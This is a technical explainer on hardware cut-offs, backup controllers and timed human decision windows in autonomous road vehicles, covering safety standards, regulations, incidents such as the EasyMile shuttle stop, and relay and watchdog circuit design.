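# Hardware cut-offs and timed human decision windows in autonomous vehicles: design, testing and limits

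## The vehicle, the cut-off and the decision window

An autonomous road vehicle is a car, van, lorry or shuttle in which a computer does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating for long stretches. This *driving computer* turns data from cameras, radar and other sensors into commands for the brakes, steering and motor. Designers have two ways to let a person or another device override those commands. A *hardware cut-off* is a switch that physically disconnects the driving computer from the parts that move the vehicle, or removes power from some of those parts. It is usually a relay, a switch that a small electric current opens or closes. A *decision window* is a fixed time in which a person may act before the vehicle carries out, changes or ends a movement.

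The cut-off and the decision window guard against different problems. The cut-off is for a computer that keeps sending commands when it should have stopped, because a program has frozen, an intruder has got in, or the "stop" button is just another input to the faulty software. The decision window is for a command that is well formed and arrives on time, but that a person who saw it coming would have refused, such as pulling out past a stopped school bus. Someone quick enough can also use the cut-off against a bad manoeuvre, but the window is little help against a broken computer if that computer runs the timer.

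### One braking command, from sensor to wheel

Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h in a city street and a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Cameras, radar and perhaps lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, send their readings to the driving computer. Its software detects the pedestrian, predicts their path and calculates that the car must slow down at, say, 4 m/s². The computer sends this request as a digital message to the *vehicle interface*, which translates it for the car's own network and often checks that it is plausible. The interface passes it to the brake controller, in many cars the same unit that runs the anti-lock brakes. The brake controller turns the request into hydraulic pressure at each wheel, the pads grip the discs, and the tyres slow the car. The chain from the computer's request to the actuator, the part that does the physical work, is the *execution path*. Engineers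 call this use of electrical signals to control the brakes, steering or propulsion *drive-by-wire*.

The brake controller can limit or override the requests it receives. Kabir, Boddupalli and colleagues (2024), in *Automotive Functional Safety*, describe a low-speed cruise control from Jaguar Land Rover that holds a set speed by requesting torque from both engine and brakes. Two control units, the powertrain module and the anti-lock brake unit, carry out the requests. Each caps the acceleration caused by the cruise control at 2.5 m/s², with one measuring it at the gearbox output shaft and the other at the four wheels. The anti-lock, stability and traction functions all take priority over the cruise request. A driving computer added to such a car would be in much the same position, because its command would be one request among several and a controller further down the path would determine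 which one reached the wheels.

An engineer can break this path at several points:

- **At the driving computer**, by removing its power or disconnecting its output. Every command stops, the good ones included.
- **Between the computer and the vehicle interface.** The computer keeps sensing and recording, but its commands no longer arrive.
- **Between the interface and the individual controllers.** Here the designer can treat the functions separately, so that the motor loses its commands while the brakes keep theirs.
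- **At the actuator's own power supply.** No command gets through from any source, and in a drive-by-wire car that may include the driver's foot on the pedal.

The cut-off could also disconnect the sensors, but the computer would then keep controlling the car without sensor data. Placing the cut-off closer to the wheels makes it more certain that no unwanted command gets through, but it also disables more of the equipment that anyone else could use to stop the car.

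### Why an unpowered car is not a safe car

A system's *safe state* is the condition it enters after a fault to keep the remaining risk acceptable. For a bench saw, that state is "off", and the same is nearly true of an electronic throttle. The National Academies' *Safety Assurance Processes for Automotive Electronics*, a chapter written when the industry's main safety standard was still a draft, describes the usual throttle design. Two sensors measure the position of the accelerator pedal, and a processor compares their readings. A second processor, called a *watchdog*, checks for abnormal behaviour that the main one has missed. If these checks find a disagreement, the system limits engine power, forces the engine to idle or shuts down the throttle motor. Two springs return the throttle plate to a nearly closed position without electricity. This design is *fail-safe*, meaning that it shuts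 down safely after a fault. However, the chapter cautions that shutting off the engine can strand a motorist in a dangerous place.

Brakes have no such resting position. If they release, the car rolls on, and if they lock at full force on a wet bend, it may leave the road. Steering is worse, because no single wheel angle is safe everywhere. Both need a *fail-operational* design, which keeps working after a fault, perhaps at reduced performance. Ordinary cars already have a modest version of this. The National Academies note that manufacturers typically split the brake hydraulics diagonally, so that if one half fails, the other still gives weaker but balanced braking. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of an automated car that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup source to bring itself to a stop.

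The central difficulty with hardware cut-offs is that they work by disabling something, and a car at speed needs nearly all of its systems. A cut-off in the wrong place shuts off the car's power supply. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, lists loss of the power supply as a "severe vehicle failure", alongside brake failure, because it would also affect a human driver.

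The vehicle instead needs a controlled way to stop. A *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the automatic manoeuvre that brings it to a stable, stopped condition when normal driving cannot continue. (UN texts write "minimum risk manoeuvre"; SAE International names the result, the "minimal risk condition".) The right stopping place depends on the circumstances. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives the examples of a motorway car with a minor sensor fault, which might pull onto the hard shoulder and stop gently, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, which might halt at once. Under draft guidance to new UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and may do so in the lane, on the shoulder, beyond the motorway exit or in the nearest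 parking spot.

The driving computer usually performs the minimal risk manoeuvre itself, so a cut-off that disconnects the computer also prevents the manoeuvre. SAE International has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for a vehicle function outside the automated driving system that brings the car to a controlled stop along its existing path when the driving system is incapacitated. A car whose cut-off can open at speed needs such a function or a driver with working controls.

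### Faults, limits and approval

ISO 26262, the international standard for the *functional safety* of road vehicles, largely determines how much engineering effort a cut-off deserves. First published in 2011, it covers faults such as broken sensors, corrupted memory and software errors. For each hazard a fault could cause, engineers rate the severity of the likely injuries (S1 to S3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The three ratings give an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. A rating of QM (quality management), which is below A, means that normal quality control is enough.

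Kabir and colleagues reproduce an analysis of an electric motor's control unit in which one hazard is the car moving forward with pedestrians in front of it. The analysts rated this S2, E4 and C3, which makes ASIL C. They rated the same movement on a city road C2 for controllability, which lowered the result to ASIL B. Adding the three numbers gives the same results as the standard's table: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. Changing one rating by one step can therefore change the result by a whole letter. Kabir and colleagues complain that the ratings rest partly on guesswork, so the same product can come out as B or C.

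Controllability is hard to show for a vehicle with nobody at the wheel, because the designer can no longer claim that the driver would catch the fault. It depends only on the chance that other road users get out of the way, so ratings will tend to rise. A cut-off also needs two analyses, one for failing to open when it should and one for opening on a motorway for no reason, and these hazards may well have different ratings.

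A driving computer can also be dangerous when every part works. Kabir and colleagues describe sensors that perform too poorly to detect an icy road, so the car keeps its speed and skids. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, which engineers call a failure of the "safety of the intended functionality". It arises when the system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, or when a person misuses the system in a foreseeable way. A watchdog that only checks whether the computer is running and on schedule would not detect the problem on the icy road, but a person or an independent sensor might.

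Both standards are guides for engineers, whereas *type approval* is law. In the European Union, Japan and other places that follow a 1958 UN agreement, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and the other parties recognise that approval. The United States and Canada let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that a UN forum adopted parallel rules for the two systems in June 2026, covering vehicles that can perform the whole driving task. The type-approval version, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the parties on 30 July with a six-month period for objections, and it fails only if more than a fifth of them object. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*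 (2026), the rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case (the manufacturer's argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring in service. A manufacturer that relies on a cut-off or a decision window will therefore have to justify it with its own evidence.

### Who is there to respond

A decision window only helps if someone is there to use it. SAE International, an engineers' association, defines six levels of driving automation, which specify who that should be. The levels apply to whichever feature is switched on, so a car can change level during a trip.

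Up to Level 2, the system may steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver is still driving and must supervise it throughout. Under UN Regulation No. 171, too, only systems at Levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage from the task. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when prompted. SAE International expects the system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the prompt. At Level 4, which is also limited to set conditions, and Level 5, which is not, the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a stop by itself. Passengers then have no driving role, and a designer may block them from taking over if that lowers the risk of a crash.

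SAE International's levels describe the role a person has by design, so a driver looking at a phone while cruise control is on is still the driver. A designer can use the level to identify who should respond, but needs experiments to estimate how likely that person is to respond in time.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, provides for an operator on board or at a distance. In the version adopted in 2022, since amended, this operator may request a minimal risk manoeuvre or confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary, but may not drive. If the vehicle also has a driver's seat for manual use, it can change between manual and automated driving only at a standstill.

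### Waiting, and four ways to do it

Delaying a decision often adds risk when a vehicle is moving. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in about 19 metres. If it waits one second before braking, it is still travelling at about 42 km/h when it reaches the point where it would have stopped. At 130 km/h, each second of delay adds 36 metres to the stopping distance. In 2018, an Uber test car whose software held back emergency braking for one second struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

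The European Commission's definitions separate "operational" functions, which work in milliseconds and include braking for an emerging hazard, from "tactical" ones, which work over seconds and include choosing a lane or overtaking. This distinction is a rough guide to where a person can intervene, since no one can approve a command in milliseconds but a person has time to object to a lane change.

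Four kinds of delay are in question, and what separates them is mostly what the vehicle does if nobody responds.

| Delay | What it is for | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Veto window | Lets a person stop a movement that the vehicle has announced | The vehicle goes ahead |
| Consent window | Lets a person approve a proposed movement | The vehicle does not make the movement |
| Takeover window | Gives a person time to resume driving while the vehicle continues | The window ends, and the vehicle should bring itself to a stop |
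| Delay before moving off | Holds a stationary vehicle for a set time before it starts | The vehicle sets off |

A car that signals a lane change, waits three seconds and then moves over unless the driver cancels is using a veto window. This takes little effort from the driver, but a sleeping driver's silence counts as agreement. A consent window treats silence as refusal. This suits the European operator confirming a manoeuvre at a standstill, where the vehicle can usually stay where it is. It would be dangerous for emergency braking, because the car would not brake if the driver didn't respond.

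The takeover window applies to Level 3 automation. Under the United Nations lane-keeping regulation, the system issues a "transition demand", and if the driver does not resume control during the period that follows, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre. The driver can also override the system at any time. The driving computer must keep driving competently during the takeover window, perhaps with the fault that prompted the demand. A cut-off that opened as soon as the fault appeared would therefore take away the driver's time to resume control.

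A delay before the vehicle moves off gives people nearby a chance to notice it and step clear, or to press a stop button if there is one. The delay can include a veto or consent window, or it can be just a chime and a pause. Because the vehicle is stationary, waiting a few seconds usually only delays the trip, but it can be dangerous if the vehicle has stopped across a tram line.

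## Choosing what to cut and what takes over

A cut-off only removes a command or a power supply, so the designer has to choose it together with the person or device that will then slow the vehicle, keep it on the road and hold it still. That person or device must act downstream of the cut and use a power supply that the cut does not affect. For example, a backup controller cannot work if it sends its requests through the wire that the relay has opened.

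### Five places to cut

| Cut | Still works | Stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Power to the driving computer | Pedals, steering, steering assistance, anti-lock brakes, lights | Sensing, the computer's own minimal risk manoeuvre, its data recording |
| The computer's command signals | All of the above, plus sensing and recording | The computer's control of the car |
| Power to the brake and steering actuators | The computer, lights, recording, any mechanical or hydraulic link from the driver | Steering assistance and anti-lock braking; without such a link, all steering and braking |
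| Propulsion alone | Steering, brakes, lights, recording | Drive torque and, in an electric car, braking by the motor |
| The whole vehicle supply | Mechanical and hydraulic parts, stored brake energy | Steering assistance, anti-lock brakes, lights, recording, radio link |

Cutting the command signals suits most cars that have a driver, including test cars, because it stops the computer from controlling the car but leaves almost everything else running, including the recording, which helps people work out later why someone pressed the button. However, the brake controller needs a defined response for when requests stop arriving. If it treats a missing request as a request for no braking, a cut during an emergency stop releases the brakes. If it holds the last request, the car may keep accelerating.

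Cutting the computer's power has the same weakness and also loses the recording, unless a separate device keeps one. Cutting power makes sense when the computer itself is the hazard, for example when it is overheating.

Cutting off the actuators is the surest way to stop the computer from controlling the vehicle, but even in a conventional car it leaves the driver with heavier steering and brakes and no anti-lock control. It therefore suits slow vehicles with brakes that engage automatically when power fails.

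Cutting propulsion alone does the least harm at speed and is a sensible first step in almost any vehicle. But it won't stop a car on a downhill slope, and it prevents the car from driving out of a dangerous place. In some petrol and diesel cars, switching off the engine also removes the source of assistance for the brakes or steering.

Cutting the whole supply is the hardest option to justify on a public road, although it looks the most thorough. The brake lights and hazard lights go out just as the car starts to slow, so drivers behind get no warning. This cut is suitable for closed sites, or for vehicles already stationary, such as after a crash or during repairs.

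### What a machine's emergency stop assumes

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. As Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* explains, a category 0 stop cuts power to the actuators immediately, so the machine stops uncontrolled. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on. According to sensor manufacturer wenglor's *Stop Category*, only categories 0 and 1 are acceptable in an emergency.

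Category 0 works for a robot arm because little can go wrong while it stops. Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that the arm may leave its programmed path, since each joint brakes as fast as it can, but an arm on a fixed base cannot move beyond its reach. For machines that coast after losing power, Schneider Electric's *Definitions* instructs operators to keep everyone out of the area until the movement ends. A car, however, keeps moving along a public road after losing power, nobody can keep people out of the next hundred metres, and it may need electricity to steer around a bend.

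Category 1 comes closer to what a moving car needs because it brings the machine to a controlled stop, then removes drive power at standstill. But the braking depends on a working controller. Schneider Electric describes this controlled phase in its own equipment as "not safety-relevant", so a designer can rely only on the removal of power. In a car, braking matters more than removing power, so the braking needs a controller that the original fault has not affected.

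A designer can treat actuators differently. For example, the motor can have a category 0 stop while the steering and brakes have a category 1 stop, and the lights stay on throughout.

The machine-safety rules do fit some driverless vehicles. In *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, a thesis written with Volvo Group, Wen and Tan (2026) used the machine-safety standard ISO 13849 to build a bench prototype for confined sites such as ports and mines. Two different processors read the stop button independently and check each other, and neither relies on the normal driving software. A mine operator can keep people off a haul road, so a simple, abrupt stop is much easier to defend there than on a motorway.

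### A driver, a second controller or stored energy

In a car with a steering column and hydraulic brakes, the driver can steer and brake without the driving computer, so cutting the computer's power or signals leaves them with a normal car. They still have to be in the seat, awake and aware that they are now driving.

*Vehicle control system* (Jones, Dacko and Kirby, 2021), a patent from Uber's self-driving subsidiary, describes a drive-by-wire controller that chooses what takes over based on whether a driver is present. The controller is separate from the driving computer and responds to triggers such as lost communication, a press on a mushroom-shaped button or a signal from a remote centre. If a driver is present, it switches to manual control. Otherwise, it brakes the car to a standstill and can steer while doing so. It detects a driver through a key switch, a weight sensor in the seat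 or the seat-belt buckle. These inputs need as much care as the cut-off itself, because if someone leaves the key in the "driver present" position, the controller could switch a moving car to manual control with nobody in the driver's seat. The patent presents a design and reports no test results.

A second controller can do more, provided it can still send commands to the actuators. In *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*, Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues propose a main controller built for performance and a simpler backup with its own sensors. When the car breaches a safety condition, such as a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead, the backup takes over and carries out one of three manoeuvres: stop in the lane, move to the emergency lane and stop, or move there and drive slowly to the nearest garage. If diagnostics find that the backup has failed, they signal the main controller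 to carry out the manoeuvre instead.

The backup is still limited by how quickly the car responds. In the model that Forrai and colleagues fitted to their vehicle, acceleration starts to change 0.3 seconds after a request. At 50 km/h, the car travels about four metres in that time.

Backups differ most in how much they can sense. Ackermann (2023) developed a fallback called "Safe Halt" with its own radar and ultrasonic sensors. *Vehicle Safe Stop*, a patent application by Jonasson and Broström (2018), describes a simpler "blind" stop for faults that disable the sensors. The system calculates in advance the highest speed from which the car could stop blind without straying too far from its intended path, and it limits the car to that speed. The simpler backup therefore makes the car drive more slowly on every trip, even when there is no fault.

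The vehicle also needs a way to decide when to switch. *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor for an Automated Vehicle* (2019) describes a supervisor that switches from the normal planning software to a safe-stop planner after a failure. The paper applies formal verification, which checks a model of the switching logic mathematically. This check can rule out a forgotten combination of modes, but it can't show that the brakes will respond.

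The last kind of successor needs no computer when the failure happens. A compressed spring or a tank of pressurised fluid can apply the brakes when a valve opens. Heavy lorries already have parking brakes that springs apply when air pressure is lost. For driverless race cars, Formula Student Germany's *FSG21 EBS Reference Design* connects the remote stop's relay to both the shutdown circuit and the emergency brake's supply, so one action cuts the drive and applies the brake. A simple stored-energy brake usually has only one setting, which may be too hard for a wet bend or too gentle to stop in time for a pedestrian.

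### Adaptive braking with no electricity

A prototype from Karlsruhe gets round the single setting by choosing the braking force before anything fails. Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, in *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, designed it for a complete electrical failure, such as one caused by lightning or a deliberate electromagnetic pulse. (The Technical University of Munich hosts the paper in its online library, but the team came from Karlsruhe's research institutes, Audi, Bosch and the inspection company TÜV SÜD.)

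While the electronics are working, a small planning computer repeatedly calculates how hard the car should brake if they all failed within the next planning interval, which lasts at most 250 milliseconds. It uses the collision risks that the normal driving software has already predicted to find the braking force with the lowest expected risk, then sets a regulating valve to match. The car does not brake yet, because a watchdog signal keeps a second valve closed, holding back hydraulic pressure in a piston accumulator. When the electronics fail, the signal stops and the second valve opens. The regulating valve holds its setting without power, so the brakes receive the pressure chosen a fraction of a second earlier and keep it until the car stops.

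Level crossings complicate this. As the car approaches the tracks, the planner first sets a braking force that would stop it before them, then has to switch to a gentler force that would stop it on the far side. The valve takes about 50 milliseconds to make the change, and a failure during that time could stop the car on the rails. Beyerer and colleagues added a third valve that switches to a fixed setting, such as full braking, while the regulating valve moves through a dangerous range. The extra planning increased calculation time on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, from about 30 to 120 milliseconds, which still allows eight plans a second.

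The team tested the parts separately:

- **Stopping distance.** They fitted the hydraulics to a Volkswagen Golf and made 70 stops from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h at three valve settings. They disabled anti-lock braking and stability control, since a real electrical failure would too. For a given speed and setting, the stopping distances fell within a range of less than 6 metres, on a good surface.
- **Staying in lane.** In 36 straight-line stops from up to 80 km/h, an electric Golf without the prototype drifted sideways by a standard deviation of 0.77 metres after 80 metres and 0.96 metres after 90.
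- **Tight turns.** In 50 further runs at up to 30 km/h, with the steering wheel turned by 180 degrees, the sideways deviation stayed below 2 metres.
- **Planning.** In simulations of a motorway entry and an urban left turn, with failures at random moments, the planner chose gentle braking when a car was close behind and harder braking when a gentle stop would have ended in oncoming traffic.

The hydraulic results are encouraging, but the steering results are weaker than they look. Beyerer and colleagues count the car as staying within a 3.5-metre lane for up to 80 metres, but they allow for only one standard deviation. A Golf has roughly 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so if the deviations follow a normal distribution, the car would cross a line in about a quarter of such stops. The plan also assumes that a lock holds the steering wheel at its angle when the power fails, but the team never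 built that lock, and a person held the wheel in the straight-line tests. The simulations lacked realistic reactions from other drivers, so the team could not estimate how many crashes the system would prevent.

### Removing only the faulty part

Most electrical faults are less severe than a lightning strike, and the aim is to stop them from spreading. A short circuit in one component can lower the voltage across the whole vehicle. The German research organisation Fraunhofer warns that this can disable all the electronics, including braking and steering. Fraunhofer and its industrial partners built a module that disconnects the faulty component while keeping power to the safety-critical ones.

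The module uses 16 transistor switches and carries up to 180 amperes. It detects a fault within 10 microseconds and needs another 300 microseconds to disconnect the faulty circuit, compared with about 20 milliseconds for an ordinary fuse. In tests with deliberate short circuits, it isolated currents of up to 700 amperes without the fault spreading, and the team also ran it in a BMW i3. The speed matters because the brake and steering computers have to keep working on low voltage until the short circuit is gone. It has little effect on stopping distance, since a car at 100 km/h travels only about half a metre in 20 milliseconds.

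Fraunhofer presents the module as a way to avoid installing a second complete electrical system. That holds for a fault in one branch, but a disconnecting switch cannot supply power if the battery fails. It also leaves a driving computer fully in control when its software is faulty but its power supply works.

For problems of perception, the equivalent is *graceful degradation*, in which the vehicle gives up some of its abilities in steps. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) defines four modes for a delivery van: full autonomy, limited autonomy, remote manual driving and emergency stop. An onboard monitor calculates a zone around the van from its speed and wheel angle, and requests an emergency stop if lidar detects an obstacle inside the zone or if the camera image becomes too blurred. A remote operator then looks at the live images. If a dustbin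 is narrowing the road, the operator can select limited autonomy, which reduces the required clearance so that the van can pass under supervision. If there are leaves on the lens, the operator has to send someone to wipe it. The van cannot return to full autonomy until the operator agrees.

The team tried this with a one-eighth-scale model car and then with a full-size vehicle on a test track. There they drove towards a fixed object at 5 to 20 metres per second, and after some adjustment the monitor requested an emergency stop one metre before impact. A car with ordinary tyres could not stop in that distance on dry asphalt, because even from 5 metres per second it would need to brake at 12.5 m/s². The test therefore shows that the monitor detects the object and requests the right mode, but not that it does so in time.

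Formal verification of the mode changes has a similar gap, because it assumes negligible delays in the sensors and in the link to the operator. The monitor also sends its request to the automated driving system, so a frozen driving computer could fail to respond to it. A vehicle that uses this method still needs a cut-off for that case.

### When stopping is the danger

A car that stops in its lane on a motorway obstructs traffic that may be travelling at 130 km/h. Hard braking also risks a rear-end collision before the car has stopped. Beyerer and colleagues therefore favour full braking for slow city driving on dry roads, and gentler braking where another car follows closely or the road is wet. Continuing to a better stopping place can also be dangerous. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over after a collision.

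A steer-by-wire car, which has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, needs a second power supply for steering that the cut-off cannot disconnect. The cut-off should also block the computer's steering commands instead of cutting power to the steering actuator, so that a driver or backup system can still steer while the car slows.

A stop can also injure the people inside. In *Crash Safety Considerations for Speed-Limited ADS Shuttles*, a report for the US road-safety regulator, Reichert, Kan and Park (2024) simulated braking at 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 g from 56 km/h, where 1 g is 9.8 m/s². Belted passengers experienced loads far below those of a crash test, whichever way they faced. Unbelted passengers did not stay in place, and at 1.0 g, one sitting sideways 80 centimetres from the nearest interior surface rolled over the armrest and landed on the floor.

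In the worst case, a standing passenger thrown against the interior had a head-injury score of 211. This is well below the limit of 700 used in US frontal crash tests, the usual threshold for serious injury. But the model represented an average-sized man hitting an energy-absorbing panel, and a frail passenger who hits a metal pole could be injured much more severely.

A sudden stop can injure passengers even at low speed. On 20 February 2020 a driverless EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, braked to a halt from 7.1 mph (11 km/h) with no obstacle in its way, and a passenger slid from her seat to the floor. WOSU, a local broadcaster, reported minor injuries. According to *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* (2024), from Smart Columbus, the city programme that ran the service, a slight steering deviation had broken one of the conditions in the shuttle's "safety chain", which must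 all hold for it to keep moving. A stop from that speed at 0.7 g takes less than half a second, which leaves passengers little time to grab a rail.

Five days later, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states (Insurance Journal, *Self-Driving EasyMile Shuttles Suspended After Passenger Injury in Ohio*, 2020). Input's *EasyMile's self-driving shuttles can't carry passengers until further notice* reported that the shuttles could still drive without passengers and mentioned a similar incident in Utah the previous July.

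In May NHTSA set out its conditions for lifting the suspension, which Smart Columbus (2020) lists as seat belts, spoken warnings, more signs, further training and performance monitoring for operators, and an alternative manual remote control. EasyMile also adjusted the safety-chain rules to make sudden stops rarer, though Smart Columbus warned this would not prevent them entirely.

EasyMile called the stop "the safest response" (quoted in Smart Cities Dive, 2020). That would be fair if the shuttle had been losing its steering, but a slight deviation at 11 km/h leaves room for a gentler stop. The published changes prepare passengers for hard braking and make it less frequent, but do not limit its force. A designer could do better by having the safety chain brake fully for an obstacle close ahead and more softly for an internal fault that poses no immediate danger.

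### The same cut at 10 and at 100 km/h

Suppose a cut-off removes power from the steering actuator and releases stored pressure that brakes the car at 5 m/s², without anti-lock control. Assume the front wheels then return to straight ahead, and ignore the time the brakes take to build pressure.

In a car park, the car is turning at 10 km/h on a circle with a 6-metre radius. It stops in 0.8 metres, after just over half a second, so it doesn't reach a person standing 1.5 metres in front of it. Because the wheels have straightened, it ends up about 5 centimetres outside its intended path.

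Now the car is doing 100 km/h in a bend with a radius of 400 metres, and it needs 77 metres and 5.6 seconds to stop. If its wheels are straight, it crosses the edge of its 3.5-metre lane after one second and about 26 metres, still doing about 80 km/h. If nothing is in the way, it stops more than 7 metres from the centre of its lane, where most roads have oncoming traffic, a barrier or a field.

Holding the steering angle fixed would help, as long as the tyres grip. The bend requires about 1.9 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which combines with the 5 m/s² of braking to make about 5.4 m/s² (the square root of 1.9² + 5²). Dry asphalt can usually provide enough grip for that, but a wet road with worn tyres may not. If the front wheels lock under braking, they no longer steer the car, whatever their angle.

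Cutting only propulsion reverses the result. At 100 km/h the steering and brakes still work, and a driver or second controller has time to use them. In the car park, if nothing applies the brakes, the car rolls about 26 metres on level ground, assuming drag slows it at 0.15 m/s², and further downhill.

One cut-off can serve both cases if its action depends on speed. The speed measurement then becomes part of the safety function, so it must not come from the driving computer. If the reading is missing, the circuit should default to its high-speed action, which leaves the steering powered.

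### Decision table

| Vehicle and situation | What to cut | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Test car with a safety driver and conventional controls | The computer's command signals | The driver, with steering assistance and anti-lock brakes still powered |
| Level 3 car on a motorway | Command signals, once the driver or a backup has control | The driver; if there is no response, a second controller |
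| Driverless car in mixed traffic | Command signals | A second controller with its own sensors; stored brake energy if that fails too |
| Steer-by-wire car in motion | Command signals, never the whole steering supply | A second controller or the driver, using a separate steering supply |
| Slow shuttle with standing or unbelted passengers | Propulsion and command signals | A separate brake controller: gentle for internal faults, full force for an imminent collision |
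| Slow vehicle on a closed site | Propulsion and actuator power | Brakes that springs or stored pressure apply |
| Any vehicle with a short circuit in one branch | That branch only | The rest of the electrical system, long enough to reach a safe stopping place |
| Stationary vehicle after a crash or during repairs | The whole supply, if rescuers do not need the lights or doors | A parking brake that holds without power |

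## Building the cut-off circuit

In most road vehicles, the cut-off should disconnect the driving computer's command signals and leave everything else running. A single relay can do that, but a relay can stick, a wire can chafe, and a computer can freeze with its "OK" output still on. The rest of the cut-off circuit handles these failures.

### From one relay to a monitored circuit

A relay has a coil and one or more pairs of contacts. Current through the coil creates a magnetic field that pulls a small arm, which moves the contacts. *Normally open* contacts touch only while current flows, because a spring separates them when the current stops. *Normally closed* contacts work the other way round.

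The computer's commands should pass through normally open relay contacts, so that the car can drive itself only while the relay's coil is energised. A blown fuse, a broken coil wire or an unplugged connector then has the same effect as pressing the stop button. With normally closed contacts, the circuit would have to energise the coil to stop the car, and a broken coil wire could go unnoticed until someone pressed the button and the car failed to stop. However, with normally open contacts, any loose connector can cause a spurious trip.

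If the commands travel over a digital network, the relay should break only the computer's transmit line. The computer can then still receive and record messages. Breaking the shared network wires could disturb messages between other controllers, including those for the brakes.

The coil current runs through all the stop switches in series, so opening any one of them releases the relay. Current should flow from the battery through a fuse, the switches and the coil, in that order, to the car's metal body, which normally serves as the negative side of the electrical system. If the wire between the switches and the coil chafes through and touches the body, the fuse blows and the relay opens. If the switches were between the coil and the body, the same fault could keep the coil energised even after someone pressed a stop switch.

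A series loop can't detect a crushed cable in which a stop button's two wires touch. When someone presses the button, its contacts open, but current keeps flowing through the short. The usual solution is to add a second channel. Each button has two separate pairs of contacts, each pair controls its own relay, and the commands pass through both relays in series, so either relay can stop them. If only one channel opens when someone presses the button, the circuit should prevent a restart.

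A relay's contacts can also weld together and stay closed after the coil loses its current. In a relay with *force-guided* contacts, a rigid link prevents the normally open and normally closed contacts from being closed at the same time, so if a normally open contact welds, the normally closed one cannot close. The designer can therefore run a small test current through the normally closed contacts of both relays, which flows only if both relays have released. This test is unreliable with ordinary relays, because one contact may weld while another still moves.

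The watchdog detects a frozen computer automatically, whereas the buttons and relays help only if someone notices the freeze. The computer must send the watchdog a changing signal, because a frozen output can stay at the "on" voltage indefinitely. *Autonomous Formula Racecar* (Tian, Ni and colleagues, 2020) describes a student race car whose main controller sends a backup brake controller a square wave that alternates between 0 and 5 volts at 50 Hz, so the level should change every 10 milliseconds. If the changes stop, the backup controller takes over the brake motor.

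The driving program itself should send each pulse to the watchdog, after finishing its calculations and checks. Many processors have a separate timer that can generate a square wave, and that timer may keep running after the program has frozen. The watchdog should also open the relays directly. If it only restarts the computer, the car may have no working controller until the software reloads.

The last part is a manual reset. Once the relays have opened, releasing the stop button should not close them again. A common method is to feed the coils through one of their own normally open contacts, which keeps them energised only once they have closed. To start them, a person has to bridge that gap with a reset button. The complete sequence is:

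1. The supply comes on with both relays open.
2. The test current confirms that both have released, and the watchdog receives valid pulses.
3. A person presses and releases the reset button, and the relays close. The circuit responds to the change in the button's state, so a jammed or taped-down button does not count.
4. The computer sends commands for zero acceleration until a person separately starts autonomous driving.

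### Two arrangements from an Uber patent

A test car with conventional controls must return them to the driver when the computer loses its connection. *System for Switching Control of an Autonomous Vehicle* (Letwin and Jones, 2017, US patent 9,616,896) describes a *double-throw* relay, which connects one wire to either of two others. A spring connects the driver's pedal or other control to the car's own control electronics when the relay's coil is off. Turning the coil on disconnects the driver's control and connects a signal generator that the computer operates.

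This design has the advantage that losing coil power both removes the computer's commands and restores the driver's. The generator imitates the driver's signals too closely for the car's electronics to tell them apart, so any check for implausible commands has to come before the relay. If nobody were in the driver's seat, losing coil power would connect the car to an untouched accelerator and brake, and it would coast.

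Each control interface in the patent has two such relays with separate activation signals. If each relay carries one of an accelerator pedal's two sensor signals, a stuck relay would cause the car to receive one signal from the driver and one from the computer. The ordinary comparison between the two pedal signals could then detect the fault.

The patent's other arrangement determines whether those relays may switch to the computer. A voltage passes in turn through the main drive-by-wire controller and the interfaces for the brakes, steering, gear selector, accelerator and auxiliary functions such as lights. Each unit has a pair of normally open relays, one on each of two parallel lines. When a unit detects the voltage from the one before it, it checks that its software is running, that it can communicate with the others and that the driver isn't using the control. It closes its relays and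 passes the voltage on only if all three checks succeed.

A latch at the far end allows autonomous driving only if the voltage arrives on both lines. The driver pulls one button to start the checks, waits for a light, and then presses another button to hand over control. If the handover does not follow within a set time, the units open their relays and all the checks must be repeated. This prevents the car from relying on brake and steering checks made minutes apart. After any fault, the car returns to manual control and must go through every stage again.

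The later patent *Drive-by-wire control system* (2020) claims the series chain in its own right, with a fault detector in each interface that opens that interface's relay.

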